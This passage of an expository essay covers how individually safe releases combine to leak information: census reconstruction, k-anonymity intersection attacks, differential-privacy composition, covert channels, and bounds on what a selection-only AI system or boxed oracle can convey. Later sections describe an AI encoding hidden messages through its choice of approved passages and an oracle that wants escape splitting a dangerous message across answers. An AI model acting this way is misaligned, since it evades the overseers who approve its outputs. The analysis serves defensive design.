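The critics were right about the population as a whole. With the commercial data, assuming that each person belonged to the largest group did better than the attack, by 45.9% to 41.2%. National match rates, which the Bureau's early results relied on, are therefore a poor measure of privacy.

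The two sides disagree about the exposed group. Abowd and colleagues count an inference as a breach if an attacker could not have made it had the person stayed out of the census. Lincoln County, West Virginia, was 96.7% White in 2020. Guessing that a resident is White reveals nothing about her census form, since the guess would be just as good if she had never filled one in. But if a block's only Asian resident were left out of its tables, no method based on them would ever guess that she was Asian. An attacker who correctly guesses the race of people like her 95% of the time must be using their own answers.

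Abowd and colleagues also fault Ruggles and Van Riper's method because it let one common kind of record match many people, which overstated how often random guessing would succeed. They answer Muralidhar by proving that only one solution exists in 70% of blocks. This settles his objection for the 97 million people in those blocks. For the other 211 million, more than one set of records may fit the published statistics, although the sets can differ only to a limited extent.

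Anyone can repeat the reconstruction with the public code and tables, but the 95% figure depends on confidential answers that the public can't see. The Bureau also had a stake in the result because it had a new privacy system to defend. Its rules did allow the journal's editor and referees to check the confidential calculations.

Desfontaines cites two later papers in reply to critics who thought the attack harmless because they considered race and ethnicity not very sensitive. Os Keyes and Abraham Flaxman showed how someone could rebuild records from successive releases and look for people whose recorded gender had changed, which could expose transgender children. Ryan Steed, Diana Qing and Steven Wu showed that someone could use public statistics to find households in subsidised housing that have more members than the rules allow and could therefore face eviction.

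He also describes an attack by Terrance Liu and colleagues that needs far fewer tables. It lists possible claims, such as that a block has exactly one resident aged 70, and then tests whether each claim holds in every set of records that fits the tables. Some claims hold in every set even when thousands of sets fit, so an attacker may be certain about one person without being able to rebuild the whole block.

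For the 2020 census, the Bureau replaced swapping with random noise based on differential privacy, a guarantee that any one person's data changes the probability of any output by at most a set factor. When Abowd and colleagues applied the new system to the 2010 data, the attacker's accuracy for the exposed group fell from 95% to about 22%, roughly the same as random guessing. Swapping half of all households reduced accuracy only to 78%. Withholding risky figures under the Bureau's 1980 rules would have removed up to 87.7% of the block tables that states use to draw electoral districts.

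### The ban on noise

The new noise made the census less accurate and, unlike swapping, was hard to overlook. On 4 June 2026, the Bureau's parent department, the Department of Commerce, banned all noise in an order titled *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026). The order covers everything that the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis publish. Staff must prefer coarsening, which means rounding, using ranges or combining groups, and may withhold figures only as a last resort.

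According to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*, published in August, the ban includes swapping and synthetic data. It therefore rules out the main protection used in the 2010 census as well as the one used in 2020. The official reason is concern that noise made the Bureau's statistics less accurate and less trustworthy, and the Bureau calls the order "a positive shift". According to Brookings' *What's the noise?* (2026), supporters also find the older methods more transparent and easier to understand.

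Many people who work with the data disagree. The department put the order into effect immediately and took no public comment, which Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) calls unprecedented as far as its authors know. NPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) quotes an unnamed Bureau employee who calls the policy "cataclysmic" and expects it to end much of the Bureau's data production if it stays in force. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked whether the department had enough technical evidence for the policy. In *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, Desfontaines predicts that future releases will be either useless compared with past ones or "incredibly unsafe", because the law still requires confidentiality and the Bureau now has fewer ways to provide it.

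Dinur and Nissim's theorem also applies to rounded counts, because it limits the size of the errors, whatever their source. A count rounded to the nearest ten is off by at most 5. If an agency publishes enough such counts about a large population, an attacker can use them like any other slightly wrong answers. When the agency withholds a cell instead, a reader can recover it by subtracting the other cells in its row from the row total, unless staff blank some of those too. Trackers exploit the same weakness. Rounding and withholding can protect people only if the agency publishes much less or rounds much more coarsely.

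Rounding is also not always more accurate than adding random noise. Suppose an official adds up 100 blocks with four residents each. If each count is rounded to the nearest ten, every block has zero residents, and so does the total. With random noise of about 5 per block, many single blocks would look absurd, but the errors would largely cancel and the total would typically be within about 50 of the true 400. That matters for electoral districts, which officials assemble from blocks. APDU, an association of data users, says in *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026) that modern methods are often more accurate than rounding, and that even critics of the 2020 noise are worried about the order.

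At a statistics conference in August, Census Bureau officials confirmed that the Bureau would stop publishing some data sets, according to attendees' notes in Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026). They denied any political aim. One official said that small groups are the hardest to protect and have also suffered most from the methods meant to protect them, which is also a fair criticism of adding noise to the statistics.

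The order's first visible effect came on 4 August, when the Bureau postponed the 2025 one-year results of the American Community Survey, its large annual survey of American households, without giving a new date. The Insights Association's *IA Raises Concerns About Indefinite Delay of ACS Data* (2026) quotes the Bureau's explanation that it was still assessing the order's impact. A month later The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organisations, urged the Commerce Secretary to resolve the problem.

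The results, released on 29 October, were the survey's first under the new policy, according to CTData's *The Census Bureau Has Implemented a New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026). They are an easy test because the Census Bureau's release notice (2026) limited the main estimates to areas with at least 65,000 people and a supplementary set to areas with at least 20,000. Smaller places are harder cases, such as the 33 Kansas counties that have fewer than 4,000 inhabitants by APDU's count.

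The Bureau plans to finish converting the survey by 2029 and to publish a trial product for the 2030 census in mid-2027. A new administration could revoke the order before that census. The order applies only to new products, so the 2010 tables remain public and anyone can still run the attack on them.

### What carries over to an AI's corpus

Some AI systems are in the same position as Dinur and Nissim's database. If a hospital lets an assistant answer questions about groups of patients, a user can try a tracker on it, or collect thousands of approximate counts and solve for individual patients' records. Refusing questions about individuals won't prevent this, and neither will small errors in the answers.

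The attacks suggest that ordinary documents in a corpus can each rule out some possibilities without revealing anything important, yet together leave only one. The census shows that this can also happen outside puzzles built for the purpose, like the secret split between two strings. The Bureau's staff designed their tables to be useful and safe, and reviewed them under rules that experts then considered sound.

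However, nobody can use Dinur and Nissim's theorem to calculate how many harmless answers about chemistry add up to a dangerous one. A census has one true table, and every published count is an equation that the table must satisfy, at least approximately, so an attacker can calculate how many answers he needs and can sometimes prove that he has recovered the table. Dangerous know-how has no such fixed form. There may be several ways to make a poison, and a sentence in a textbook is not an equation about any of them. No solver can certify that a set of instructions would work in a laboratory, and some of the skill may not be in any text.

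This can make an attacker's task harder, since he may have to test his conclusions by experiment. It can also make the task easier, because the census attacker has to find the one true table, while someone looking for a poison can use any method that works, including one the reviewers didn't have in mind.

Adding random errors to the figures, the best defence for published statistics, is also of little use for an assistant's answers. A town planner can work with population counts that are each off by five, because the errors mostly cancel when she adds them up, but a nurse who asks an assistant for a dose needs that particular number to be right.

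## What do composition theorems guarantee about many safe releases?

All the tables in the census attack came from one agency, which could have tested them together before publishing. Organisations that don't know each other's plans can't test their releases together, so each needs a guarantee that still holds after the others have published. Composition refers to what happens to a guarantee when someone combines several releases that each satisfy it. Some guarantees weaken at a known rate, while others can fail completely.

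### Two hospitals and one patient

One common way to anonymise medical records is to blur details that could identify patients until several patients look alike. In a k-anonymous table, every record has the same blurred details as at least k − 1 others. A 28-year-old woman might appear as "under 30", with the last two digits of her zip code removed, alongside three other patients with the same description. The diagnoses stay exact because researchers need them.

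Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, imagine two hospitals in the same city that each publish such a table. Alice's employer knows her age, her zip code and that she recently went to both hospitals. Four records in the first table fit her, and their diagnoses are AIDS, heart disease and two viral infections. Six records in the second table fit her, with one case of AIDS, one of flu, two of tuberculosis and two of cancer. Only AIDS is on both lists, so the employer learns that Alice has AIDS.

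In an intersection attack, the attacker lists the diagnoses for a person's group in each table and keeps those that appear on every list. This works if the attacker can tell which group the person belongs to and if the tables give exact diagnoses.

Ganta and colleagues tested the attack on two databases of census records, Adult (30,162 people) and IPUMS (70,187 people), with occupation as the secret. From each database they drew two random samples that had 5,000 people in common. They made each sample k-anonymous separately, then attacked the 5,000. With k = 5, they learned the exact occupation of about 12% of these people in Adult and about 60% in IPUMS. They narrowed the possibilities to four or fewer for more than 60% in Adult and about 95% in IPUMS. One likely reason for the gap is that Adult has only 14 occupations and IPUMS has 247. When there are few occupations, a large group may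 include nearly all of them, so comparing two such groups rules out very little.

Larger groups made the attack less successful, while a third and fourth release made it more successful, mainly when the groups were small. Ganta and colleagues also tested two stricter rules: ℓ-diversity, which requires a good mix of occupations in every group, and t-closeness, which requires each group's mix to resemble that of the whole table. Both rules still exposed many people, because two varied lists may share only one entry. The rules also blurred the data far more. In IPUMS with k = 10, the average group grew from 45 people to about 450 under ℓ-diversity and to nearly 1,300 under t-closeness.

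These success rates assume that the attacker always finds the right group. For one of the anonymisation methods, a simple heuristic found it only about 70% of the time. Nobody designed the anonymisation rules for independent releases, so Ganta and colleagues reasonably don't regard their results as a flaw in them, but the rules still don't protect Alice.

### A guarantee about one person's data

Differential privacy, the basis of the noise in the 2020 census, does compose. It is a property of the procedure that produces a release, so nobody can tell whether a table satisfies it just by reading the table. Let M be a procedure that takes a database and produces an output, using some randomness. Two databases are neighbours if one is the same as the other plus one person's record. M is ε-differentially private if, for all neighbours x and x′ and every set T of possible outputs,

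Pr[M(x) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ T].

Adding or removing one person's record can't change the probability of any result by more than a factor of e^ε. With ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.105, so a result that has a 20% chance without Alice's record has at most a 22.1% chance with it.

A simple example is randomised response, a way of asking people embarrassing questions. Each respondent secretly uses a random device to decide whether to answer truthfully, with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), or lie. With ε = 0.1, they tell the truth 52.5% of the time, so a single "yes" reveals very little. But a researcher who knows this probability and has a million answers can estimate the true share of yeses to within about a percentage point.

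A curator can instead add random noise to counts. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, gives the example of an employer that pays for its staff's health insurance and regularly learns how many of them are having cancer treatment. If the count rises by one on the day a new employee starts, the employer can guess that the new employee is having treatment. With ε = 0.1, the noise in each count has a typical size of about 14, which hides a change of one. Noise of that size would make the counts useless for a firm of 50 people but would hardly matter to an insurer with a million members.

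### Adding up the releases

Suppose k procedures each satisfy the definition with the same ε, use their own fresh randomness, and publish results about the same people. Take any neighbours x and x′ and any list of results y₁, …, yₖ. Because the procedures' randomness is independent, the probability of the whole list is the product of the probabilities of the single results. The ratio between the two databases is therefore also a product:

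Pr[y₁, …, yₖ from x] / Pr[y₁, …, yₖ from x′] ≤ e^ε × … × e^ε = e^(kε).

This proves basic composition, the rule that k releases that are each ε-differentially private are together kε-differentially private. If the values of ε differ, they add up. Two hospitals that each publish at ε = 0.1 expose Alice to a total privacy loss of at most 0.2, even if neither knows the other exists.

Steinke shows that kε is the best possible bound of this kind. In his example, k noisy counts all include the same person, and the ratio reaches e^(kε) only if the noise in every count is positive. The chance of that is 1 in 2^k, which for 100 counts is less than one in 10^30. It seems wasteful to let such a remote possibility determine the bound, so researchers often use a looser definition, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, which adds a small allowance:

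Pr[M(x) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ T] + δ.

δ is roughly the probability that the guarantee fails, and it has to be much smaller than one divided by the number of people in the database. Ganta and colleagues mention a procedure that picks one person at random and publishes their entire record, including their name. With a million people, this procedure satisfies the looser definition with ε = 0 and δ = 10⁻⁶.

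With this allowance, a result from 2010 called advanced composition often gives a smaller total. As Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013) state it in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, k releases at ε together satisfy the looser definition with a failure probability of δ′ and

ε′ = ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1).

The first term grows with the square root of k because the evidence in the releases partly cancels. Some noisy results make it look as if Alice is in the database and others as if she isn't, much as the errors in Dinur and Nissim's random groups mostly cancelled. The second term allows for the slight tendency of the evidence to point to the truth. With ε = 0.1 and δ′ = 10⁻⁶, the two bounds are:

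| Number of releases | Basic | Advanced |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 27 |

For 100 releases, the first term is about 5.3 and the second about 1.05. For ten releases, the basic bound is smaller and holds without any allowance for failure. The advanced bound becomes the smaller one at 35 releases. Both are always valid, so a curator can use whichever is smaller.

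Kairouz and colleagues then worked out the exact worst case. It is about 4.8 for 100 releases with the same ε and δ′, and almost exactly the basic bound of 1 for ten releases.

Even a bound of 4.8 gives little protection, since e^4.8 is about 120. After 100 releases, some results could be 120 times as likely with Alice's record as without it, although each release alone could change a result's probability by only about a tenth. These are upper limits, and the actual loss may be much smaller. But to keep the basic bound at 1 for 100 counts, a curator would have to add noise to each count with a typical size of about 141. Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, accepts that "overly accurate answers to too many questions will destroy privacy", and says research on the method aims to postpone that point as long as possible.

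### What readers do with a release and what they already know

Nothing a reader does to an output can weaken the guarantee, unless they go back to the data. Suppose someone runs a program on the published results and it prints "Alice is ill". The definition covers every set of possible results, including the set that makes the program print this, so Alice's record can change the probability of the message by at most a factor of e^ε. The same holds if the program is a language model that summarises the release or looks for patterns in it.

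Outside knowledge doesn't weaken the guarantee either. A reader who already knows something should revise their beliefs according to how likely the output was under each possibility, and differential privacy limits how much one person's record can affect those likelihoods. Ganta and colleagues compare a case where the curator uses Alice's real record with one where the curator replaces it with a default value. Whatever the reader believed beforehand, the probability they assign to any claim after seeing a given output differs between the two cases by at most e^ε − 1, or about 10.5 percentage points when ε = 0.1. They also proved a version for the looser definition. A curator therefore doesn't have to guess what readers already know, whereas an official judging a mosaic claim does.

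Kairouz and colleagues' bounds hold even when a reader chooses each question after seeing the previous answers. In *Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy*, Vadhan and Wang (2021) considered a harder case, in which someone questions several organisations' systems at once and uses one system's answers to choose questions for another. They proved that all three bounds still hold if each system satisfies the strict definition without δ. For systems that need δ, they proved only a weaker bound.

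If thirty organisations publish statistics about Alice over her lifetime, her total exposure is at most the sum of their values of ε. But nobody is responsible for calculating that sum or for stopping a thirty-first organisation from publishing.

### The impossibility of harming no one

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a stronger goal, that nobody should be able to use a database to learn anything about a person that they couldn't have learned without it. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, proved that no useful database can meet this goal in general.

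One example uses the height of the American radio host Terry Gross. Suppose her exact height is private, and a database publishes the average heights of women of different nationalities. Someone has heard that she is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. The remark reveals little by itself, but anyone who hears it and looks up the average learns her height, even if she is not in the database.

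The general proof splits a secret between the release, which serves as a one-time pad, and a separate message. A useful release must tell readers something they couldn't have predicted, for instance the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions. Suppose the answers are 0110 and the secret is 1011. Somebody who knows both adds them digit by digit, without carrying, and passes on 1101, which reveals nothing about the secret without the release. Real answers are rarely as random as coin tosses, so Dwork and Naor first extract nearly random digits from a longer series of answers. In the simplest version of the proof, the answers must contain at least three times as many bits of unpredictability as the secret has digits, plus a margin. Adding modest noise to the answers doesn't prevent the attack, because error-correcting codes let the reader recover the pad from answers that are slightly wrong.

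One objection is that the person who prepares the outside information already knows the secret and could simply reveal it. Dwork and Naor concede that their adversary is "arguably contrived". The theorem shows only that nobody can guarantee that a useful release will be harmless regardless of what readers already know. It doesn't show that useful releases usually harm people. Cryptographers can offer a similar guarantee for encrypted messages because the intended reader has a key and the eavesdropper doesn't. With a published database, the honest user and the adversary read the same thing.

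Differential privacy therefore limits only the harm that a person risks by taking part in a study. In Dwork's example, a study finds that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer then raises the premiums of Mary, who smokes. Her premiums would have risen even if she had not taken part, so differential privacy does not prevent the increase.

This makes differential privacy a poor fit for dangerous knowledge in an AI's corpus. An operator could treat each document as one person's record and limit its effect on the answers. But if ten textbooks explain the same dangerous reaction, the assistant could describe it without depending much on any one of them, just as the study could report its finding without Mary. Yet the limit would keep a hospital assistant from relying on the one guideline that covers a patient's drug, which it often has to do.

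### When secure devices leak together

Computer security researchers encountered the composition problem in the 1980s while trying to build systems that handled both secret and public information. One standard they used was noninterference, which means that what users without a clearance see doesn't depend on what cleared users do. Daryl McCullough extended it to systems whose outputs are partly random or otherwise unpredictable. In *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988), he showed that two systems can each meet such a standard and still leak when connected.

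*Multilevel Security*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, gives an example. A device adds two secret inputs and a random pad, again without carrying. It sends the result to a public output and a copy of the pad to a secret output. If the first input is 1011, the second is 0000 and the pad is 0110, the public output is 1101, which reveals nothing about the inputs to anyone without the pad.

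A cable from the secret output to the second secret input leaks nothing to the public by itself, because both sockets are secret. But with the cable connected, the device adds the pad twice, and 1011 + 0110 + 0110 is 1011, so the secret appears on the public output.

Feedback between systems can break a security property that would otherwise hold when they are combined. In *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, McLean (1994) compared three ways of combining systems: running them side by side, passing one's output to the next, and letting the second send results back to the first. McCullough's extended form of noninterference is preserved in the first two cases but not, in general, in the third. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference composes when there is no feedback, and found a way of connecting systems that preserves it even with feedback.

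*A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) recommends a standard called restrictiveness. If every component satisfies it, so does the whole system, however the components are connected. But a property can survive composition and still be too weak to rely on. McLean gives the example of noninference, which requires only that whatever the public sees could also have happened with no secret activity. Noninference survives feedback, but in some systems it still lets secret inputs affect what the public sees.

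The problem also affects more recent software. *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* (Rafnsson and Sabelfeld) shows that two programs can each satisfy the condition that several practical security tools enforce, but form an insecure system when they run in parallel.

Someone questioning an AI assistant can use one answer to frame the next question. Differential privacy has composition theorems that allow for questions that depend on earlier answers. A reviewer who approves each answer without seeing the rest of the conversation has no such theorem to rely on.

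### What item-by-item approval lacks

The split secret seems to be a counterexample to basic composition. Neither document alone reveals anything about the secret, so each satisfies the definition with ε = 0. Basic composition appears to give a total of 0 + 0 = 0, but the two documents together reveal the whole secret.

The theorem doesn't apply because it requires fresh randomness for each release, and both documents depend on the same four coin tosses. The guarantees for separate releases add up only if each one also holds for a reader who has seen the earlier releases, and a reviewer who reads documents one at a time never checks this.

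Calculating a score for each document would not be enough either. K-anonymity gives every table a score, but it has no rule for combining the scores. In Alice's case, a table with k = 4 and another with k = 6 together left only one possible diagnosis.

None of these results shows that combining harmless items is usually dangerous. In the Adult database, the attack found no exact match for about 88% of people. The theorems show that safety adds up predictably when the guarantee composes and its conditions hold. Approving items one by one is not such a guarantee, so approving a thousand documents this way sets no limit on what they reveal together.

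Tinto (1992), in *The Design and Evaluation of INFOSEC Systems*, recommended that engineers instead first decide what the whole system must guarantee, then derive a requirement for each part, and finally check that the assembled parts deliver the guarantee. "Composition does not occur by accident!" he wrote, pointing out that nobody connects a video recorder, a carburettor and a toaster and then asks what security policy they enforce.

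## How much can a system convey by only choosing approved passages?

In the cases so far, the secret was somewhere in the released material, even if no single item revealed it. A selection-only system can convey things that are nowhere in its passages, because the reader also sees which passage it chose. The amount it can convey this way depends on the number of choices it has, which an operator can count.

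### Counting the choices

Suppose each of a system's replies must be one of 1,048,576 (2^20) approved passages. Picking out one passage takes twenty yes-or-no questions, so each reply carries up to 20 bits. In general, one choice among M passages carries up to log₂ M bits, and k choices carry up to k log₂ M bits, because there are M^k possible sequences. Fifty replies from this corpus carry up to 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, which is enough for a sentence of about twenty words at one byte per letter.

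This count does not depend on the content of the passages. A reader who already has every passage learns just as much, because the information is in which passage the system chooses. Suppose a museum's assistant can return only a paragraph about opening hours or a paragraph about parking. If a visitor and the assistant both take the first to mean "yes" and the second to mean "no", the assistant can answer any yes-or-no question, including questions about the alarm, even though a reviewer would find nothing wrong with either paragraph.

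The assistant must get the answer from somewhere, though. A search program that only matches words can use only the question and the corpus, so if the corpus as a whole reveals nothing about the alarm, neither will the program's choices. But a language model's choices can depend on anything it learned in training. A selection-only system may therefore convey outside information even though all the words in its answers come from the corpus.

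To receive a coded message, the reader must also know how to interpret the choice of passages. A reader who wants the information can explain the code in the question, and a system that follows instructions might use it without having any bad goal of its own. A reader who takes the passages at face value won't receive a coded message, but the selection can still mislead them, as the pension adviser's did.

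These figures are upper limits, and an operator can lower them by requiring every passage to be relevant to the question. If eight passages are typically relevant, each choice carries at most 3 bits, and fifty replies carry at most 150.

### A limit on guessing

A count of bits is useful for safety only if it limits what a reader can find out. Mutual information, the measure in the earlier examples, is reliable when it is zero, but other values can mislead because it is an average. Geoffrey Smith's *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009) shows this with two small programs that handle a secret random number of 128 binary digits. The first publishes the whole number if it is divisible by 8, and otherwise publishes only a 1. The second always publishes the last 17 digits. The mutual information is about 16.2 bits for the first and 17 bits for the second, so the two seem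 about equally bad. But the first reveals the entire secret an eighth of the time, while the second always leaves the reader with a 1 in 2^111 chance of guessing it.

Smith therefore measures the chance that a reader guesses the secret correctly in one try. Write P(s) for the probability of each possible secret s before the reader sees anything, and P(y | s) for the probability that the system gives the sequence of replies y if the secret is s. The reader's best strategy is to guess whichever secret is most probable given y. Their overall chance of success is then

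Σ_y max_s P(y | s) P(s).

No P(y | s) is greater than 1, so no term in the sum is greater than max_s P(s), which is the reader's chance without any replies. If m sequences of replies are possible, the sum has m terms, and therefore

chance after the replies ≤ m × chance before.

Leakage is how much a system's output improves a reader's chance of guessing a secret. Here it is the base-2 logarithm of the chance of guessing correctly after seeing the output divided by the chance before, so a system that can produce m different sequences of passages leaks at most log₂ m bits. It leaks exactly that much if all secrets are equally likely and each secret always produces the same output. Smith gives the example of an election with six voters, each equally likely to choose either of two candidates. A candidate's total has seven possible values, and publishing it raises the chance of guessing everyone's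 vote from 1 in 64 to 7 in 64.

Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018) proved in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* that the bound also holds if the reader wants only part of the secret, gets several guesses, accepts an answer that is nearly right, or decides what to guess after seeing the replies. They separate the reader's final chance into two factors, the chance of guessing the secret beforehand and the leakage, and the designer can control only the leakage. Auxiliary information can make the starting chance much higher, but the replies still multiply that chance by no more than m.

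The bound is an average over all possible replies, so a reader who gets a lucky reply may learn more than the bound. If someone guesses a random key and asks whether the guess is right, a "yes" reveals the whole key, but they will almost never get one.

An operator must also count everything the reader can observe, including error messages, refusals and delays. Issa and colleagues cite an attack by Zhang and Wang on a program for logging in to remote computers. The program encrypted what people typed but sent each keystroke immediately, so an attacker could use the timing alone to cut the search for a password by a factor of at least 250. If a reader can tell a quick reply from a slow one, a system with two passages has four possible replies.

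### Long keys and short hints

How much protection the bound gives depends on the secret. In this table, all possible values of each secret are equally likely:

| Secret | Chance before | Highest chance after 20 bits | Bits that settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 128-bit key | 2^-128 | 2^-108 | 128 |
| A six-digit code | 1 in 1,000,000 | certain | 20 |
| One of 1,000 known options | 1 in 1,000 | certain | 10 |
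| A yes-or-no fact | 1 in 2 | certain | 1 |

After one reply from the corpus of 1,048,576 passages, a reader has at most a 2^-108 chance of guessing the key (about 1 in 3 × 10^32), which is too small to be a practical threat. After six replies the chance could be as high as 1 in 256, and seven could convey the whole key.

The bound does little to protect against a short hint. Suppose a team has narrowed a problem down to 1,000 known options and can't test them all. Ten bits are enough to identify the option that works, and the system can convey them in one reply. Although the team did nearly all the work, the hint may be the only thing it lacked.

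A long text takes more replies to convey than a key. A page of 3,000 letters is 24,000 bits at one byte per letter, or 1,200 replies of 20 bits each. Compressing the text would reduce that number. Several users could also share the work, so a limit on each session wouldn't limit the total.

How much a series of replies reveals depends on the questions as well as the number of replies. Smith compares guessing a password with asking whether it comes before or after a given point in a list. Each yes-or-no reply leaks at most one bit in both cases. With a four-digit code, twenty wrong guesses rule out only twenty of the 10,000 possibilities, while fourteen well-chosen before-or-after questions always find the code. Smith notes that this raises concerns about composition, because two questions with the same score can reveal very different amounts when asked in a series. A reviewer who scores replies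 one by one would miss the difference. Counting the possible sequences of replies still gives a valid bound for the whole conversation in both cases. Twenty password guesses have only 21 possible outcomes, since the reader stops after a "yes", whereas twenty before-or-after questions can have more than a million.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists first met this problem with ordinary programs. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asks how a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data can stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. The customer can tell from wrong results that the program has done its job badly, but will usually see no sign of a leak.

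Lampson sorts possible leaks by route. A program might leave data in storage that an outsider can read. It might use a legitimate channel, such as the bill, which the owner has to see. Or it might use what he calls a covert channel, one that nobody intended for communication, such as the program's effect on how busy the computer is. He thought a strict format for bills could reduce what they convey to "a few bits or tens of bits", but that reducing it to zero would require much more drastic measures.

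By that classification, the choice of an approved passage is a legitimate channel, like the bill, because everyone expects the reader to see the passage. Engineers now often use "covert channel" more broadly. *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) defines it as any communication channel that exists in a computer system contrary to the system's design. That definition includes a code made of harmless passages.

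Complete isolation would solve the problem, but Lampson calls it "quite impractical", since even reading a file can reveal something to another program. He proposes instead that the customer should determine everything the program puts into its legitimate and covert channels. The equivalent for a selection-only system is a fixed table, written by the operator, that matches each question with a passage. The choice of passage then can't reveal anything the system knows, but the operator would hardly need an AI to look up passages in a table. For customers who can accept some leakage, Lampson also mentions the less demanding option of limiting the capacity of the covert channels. Counting passages and replies applies the same idea to the system's answers.

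Covert channels have proved hard to close. In a 1975 reply to Lampson, Steven Lipner concluded that closing them seemed to impose a "direct and unreasonable performance penalty", according to lecture notes from Purdue University. Moskowitz and Kang, at the US Naval Research Laboratory, argued that many practical systems can never eliminate them. For example, a reliable database confirms that it has received an update, and the timing of that confirmation can carry information.

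They also warned against relying on a low capacity, which engineers usually define as a long-run rate. In one example, the first bit takes one clock tick to send, the second takes two, the third takes four, and so on. The long-run rate is zero, yet four bits arrive without error in 15 ticks. They therefore proposed a "small message criterion", which accounts for the message's length and how accurately it arrives. The same objection applies to a limit on replies per hour. With one 20-bit reply an hour, the page of 3,000 letters would take 50 days, but the ten-bit hint would arrive in the first reply.

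### Sandboxes and the count

A sandbox can close many of the routes on Lampson's list, including shared storage and contact with other programs. If the operator also releases replies at fixed times, the reader learns nothing from how long each one took. These measures matter because the bound is valid only if m includes everything the reader or anyone else can observe. A system that can send email, for example, has far more possible outputs than it has passages.

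A sandbox doesn't reduce the number of passages the system can choose from or the number of replies it can send, so fifty replies from the large corpus can still carry 1,000 bits.

### Oracles with a short list of answers

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined ways of controlling an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, and concluded that "even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges". *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) cites it for the argument that isolating an oracle does little to guarantee safety if its goals conflict with its users'.

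Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed limiting the answers an oracle can give. For the worst case, they assumed that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and wants to escape, and that at least one possible output would get someone to release it. Their "low-bandwidth" oracle can only choose from a list of answers that its designers know or strongly suspect to be safe. In the most extreme version, it answers one question with yes or no, and Armstrong and O'Rourke consider it highly unlikely that either answer would lead to its release. For longer answers, the designers could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones.

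The proposal requires an oracle that cares only about the reward for its next answer, because otherwise it might give a series of answers that are each safe but dangerous together. Using several oracles creates the same risk. Suppose the designers are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so each answer takes 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first half and another for the second. If nobody can check the first half until the second arrives, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend splitting a question only if people can verify each part, and reward the oracle for it, before asking for the next.

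A short answer can also change the thing it predicts. If an oracle names the share that will rise most next week, investors may buy it and push up the price. The worst questions for such an oracle are those where naming an unlikely outcome can make it likely. Longer answers give the oracle more room to do this because it can choose its phrasing, and *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that it may pick wording that makes its prediction come true.

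Armstrong and O'Rourke also designed a "counterfactual" oracle, which has no incentive to manipulate people because it earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer and an automatic system checks it. Its answers can be long, but they describe a world slightly different from the real one, in which nobody sees the prediction. They tested the idea in a simulation in which a small neural network predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed the result, so a company that would have made a profit of 6 made 7.8 when a forecast of 6 was published. The network's error fell to zero for forecasts that nobody saw but not for published ones.

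Both designs protect people from the oracle's goals, but neither stops a reader from misusing honest answers. The team with 1,000 options could find the right one by asking a truthful yes-or-no oracle ten questions. Bits also measure how much a reader can learn, not how much harm can follow, since a single "yes" could lead an investor to sell everything or a general to attack.

### Rearranging approved code

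Software offers an extreme example of harmless pieces becoming harmful when put in a certain order. Shacham (2007), in *The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone*, showed that an attacker can combine short pieces of code already on a computer to perform arbitrary computation. *Return-Oriented Programming*, a later, fuller account, extends the result to a second, very different type of processor.

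The analogy with a selection-only system holds in that approving every piece doesn't limit what the pieces can do in a new order. But a processor carries out each instruction the same way regardless of who arranged the sequence or why, while passages have no such fixed effect on people. The system can spell out a message with paragraphs about parking, for example, only if the reader knows the code.

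The museum guide's limit applies in both cases. Rearranged code can't read a password from a machine it isn't connected to, and a system that chooses passages can't reveal a secret it doesn't have and can't infer.

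## Can recombining known material produce new knowledge?

A corpus may imply things that none of its authors or reviewers knew. In the best-known example, from medicine, one man compared the titles of articles by specialists in different fields who had not read each other's work.

### Fish oil and cold fingers

In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, in which small blood vessels in the fingers and toes tighten too much in the cold and cut off blood flow. No published paper had suggested this, but every step of his argument was already in print.

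*EpiphaNet*, a paper on a later tool for making such discoveries, describes the steps. A search for articles on Raynaud's turned up a few reports that patients' blood was thicker than normal and their red cells less flexible. This suggested looking at factors that affect the blood. Some articles whose titles didn't mention Raynaud's reported that eating fish oil makes blood thinner and red cells more flexible. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* adds that clot-forming blood cells clump together more in Raynaud's patients and less in people who take fish oil.

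Swanson's argument drew on 25 articles about fish oil and 34 about the blood changes that might relieve Raynaud's, and no citations connected the two groups. He called such facts "undiscovered public knowledge". Each article made sense on its own, and nobody had arranged for them to fit together, unlike the two halves of a split secret.

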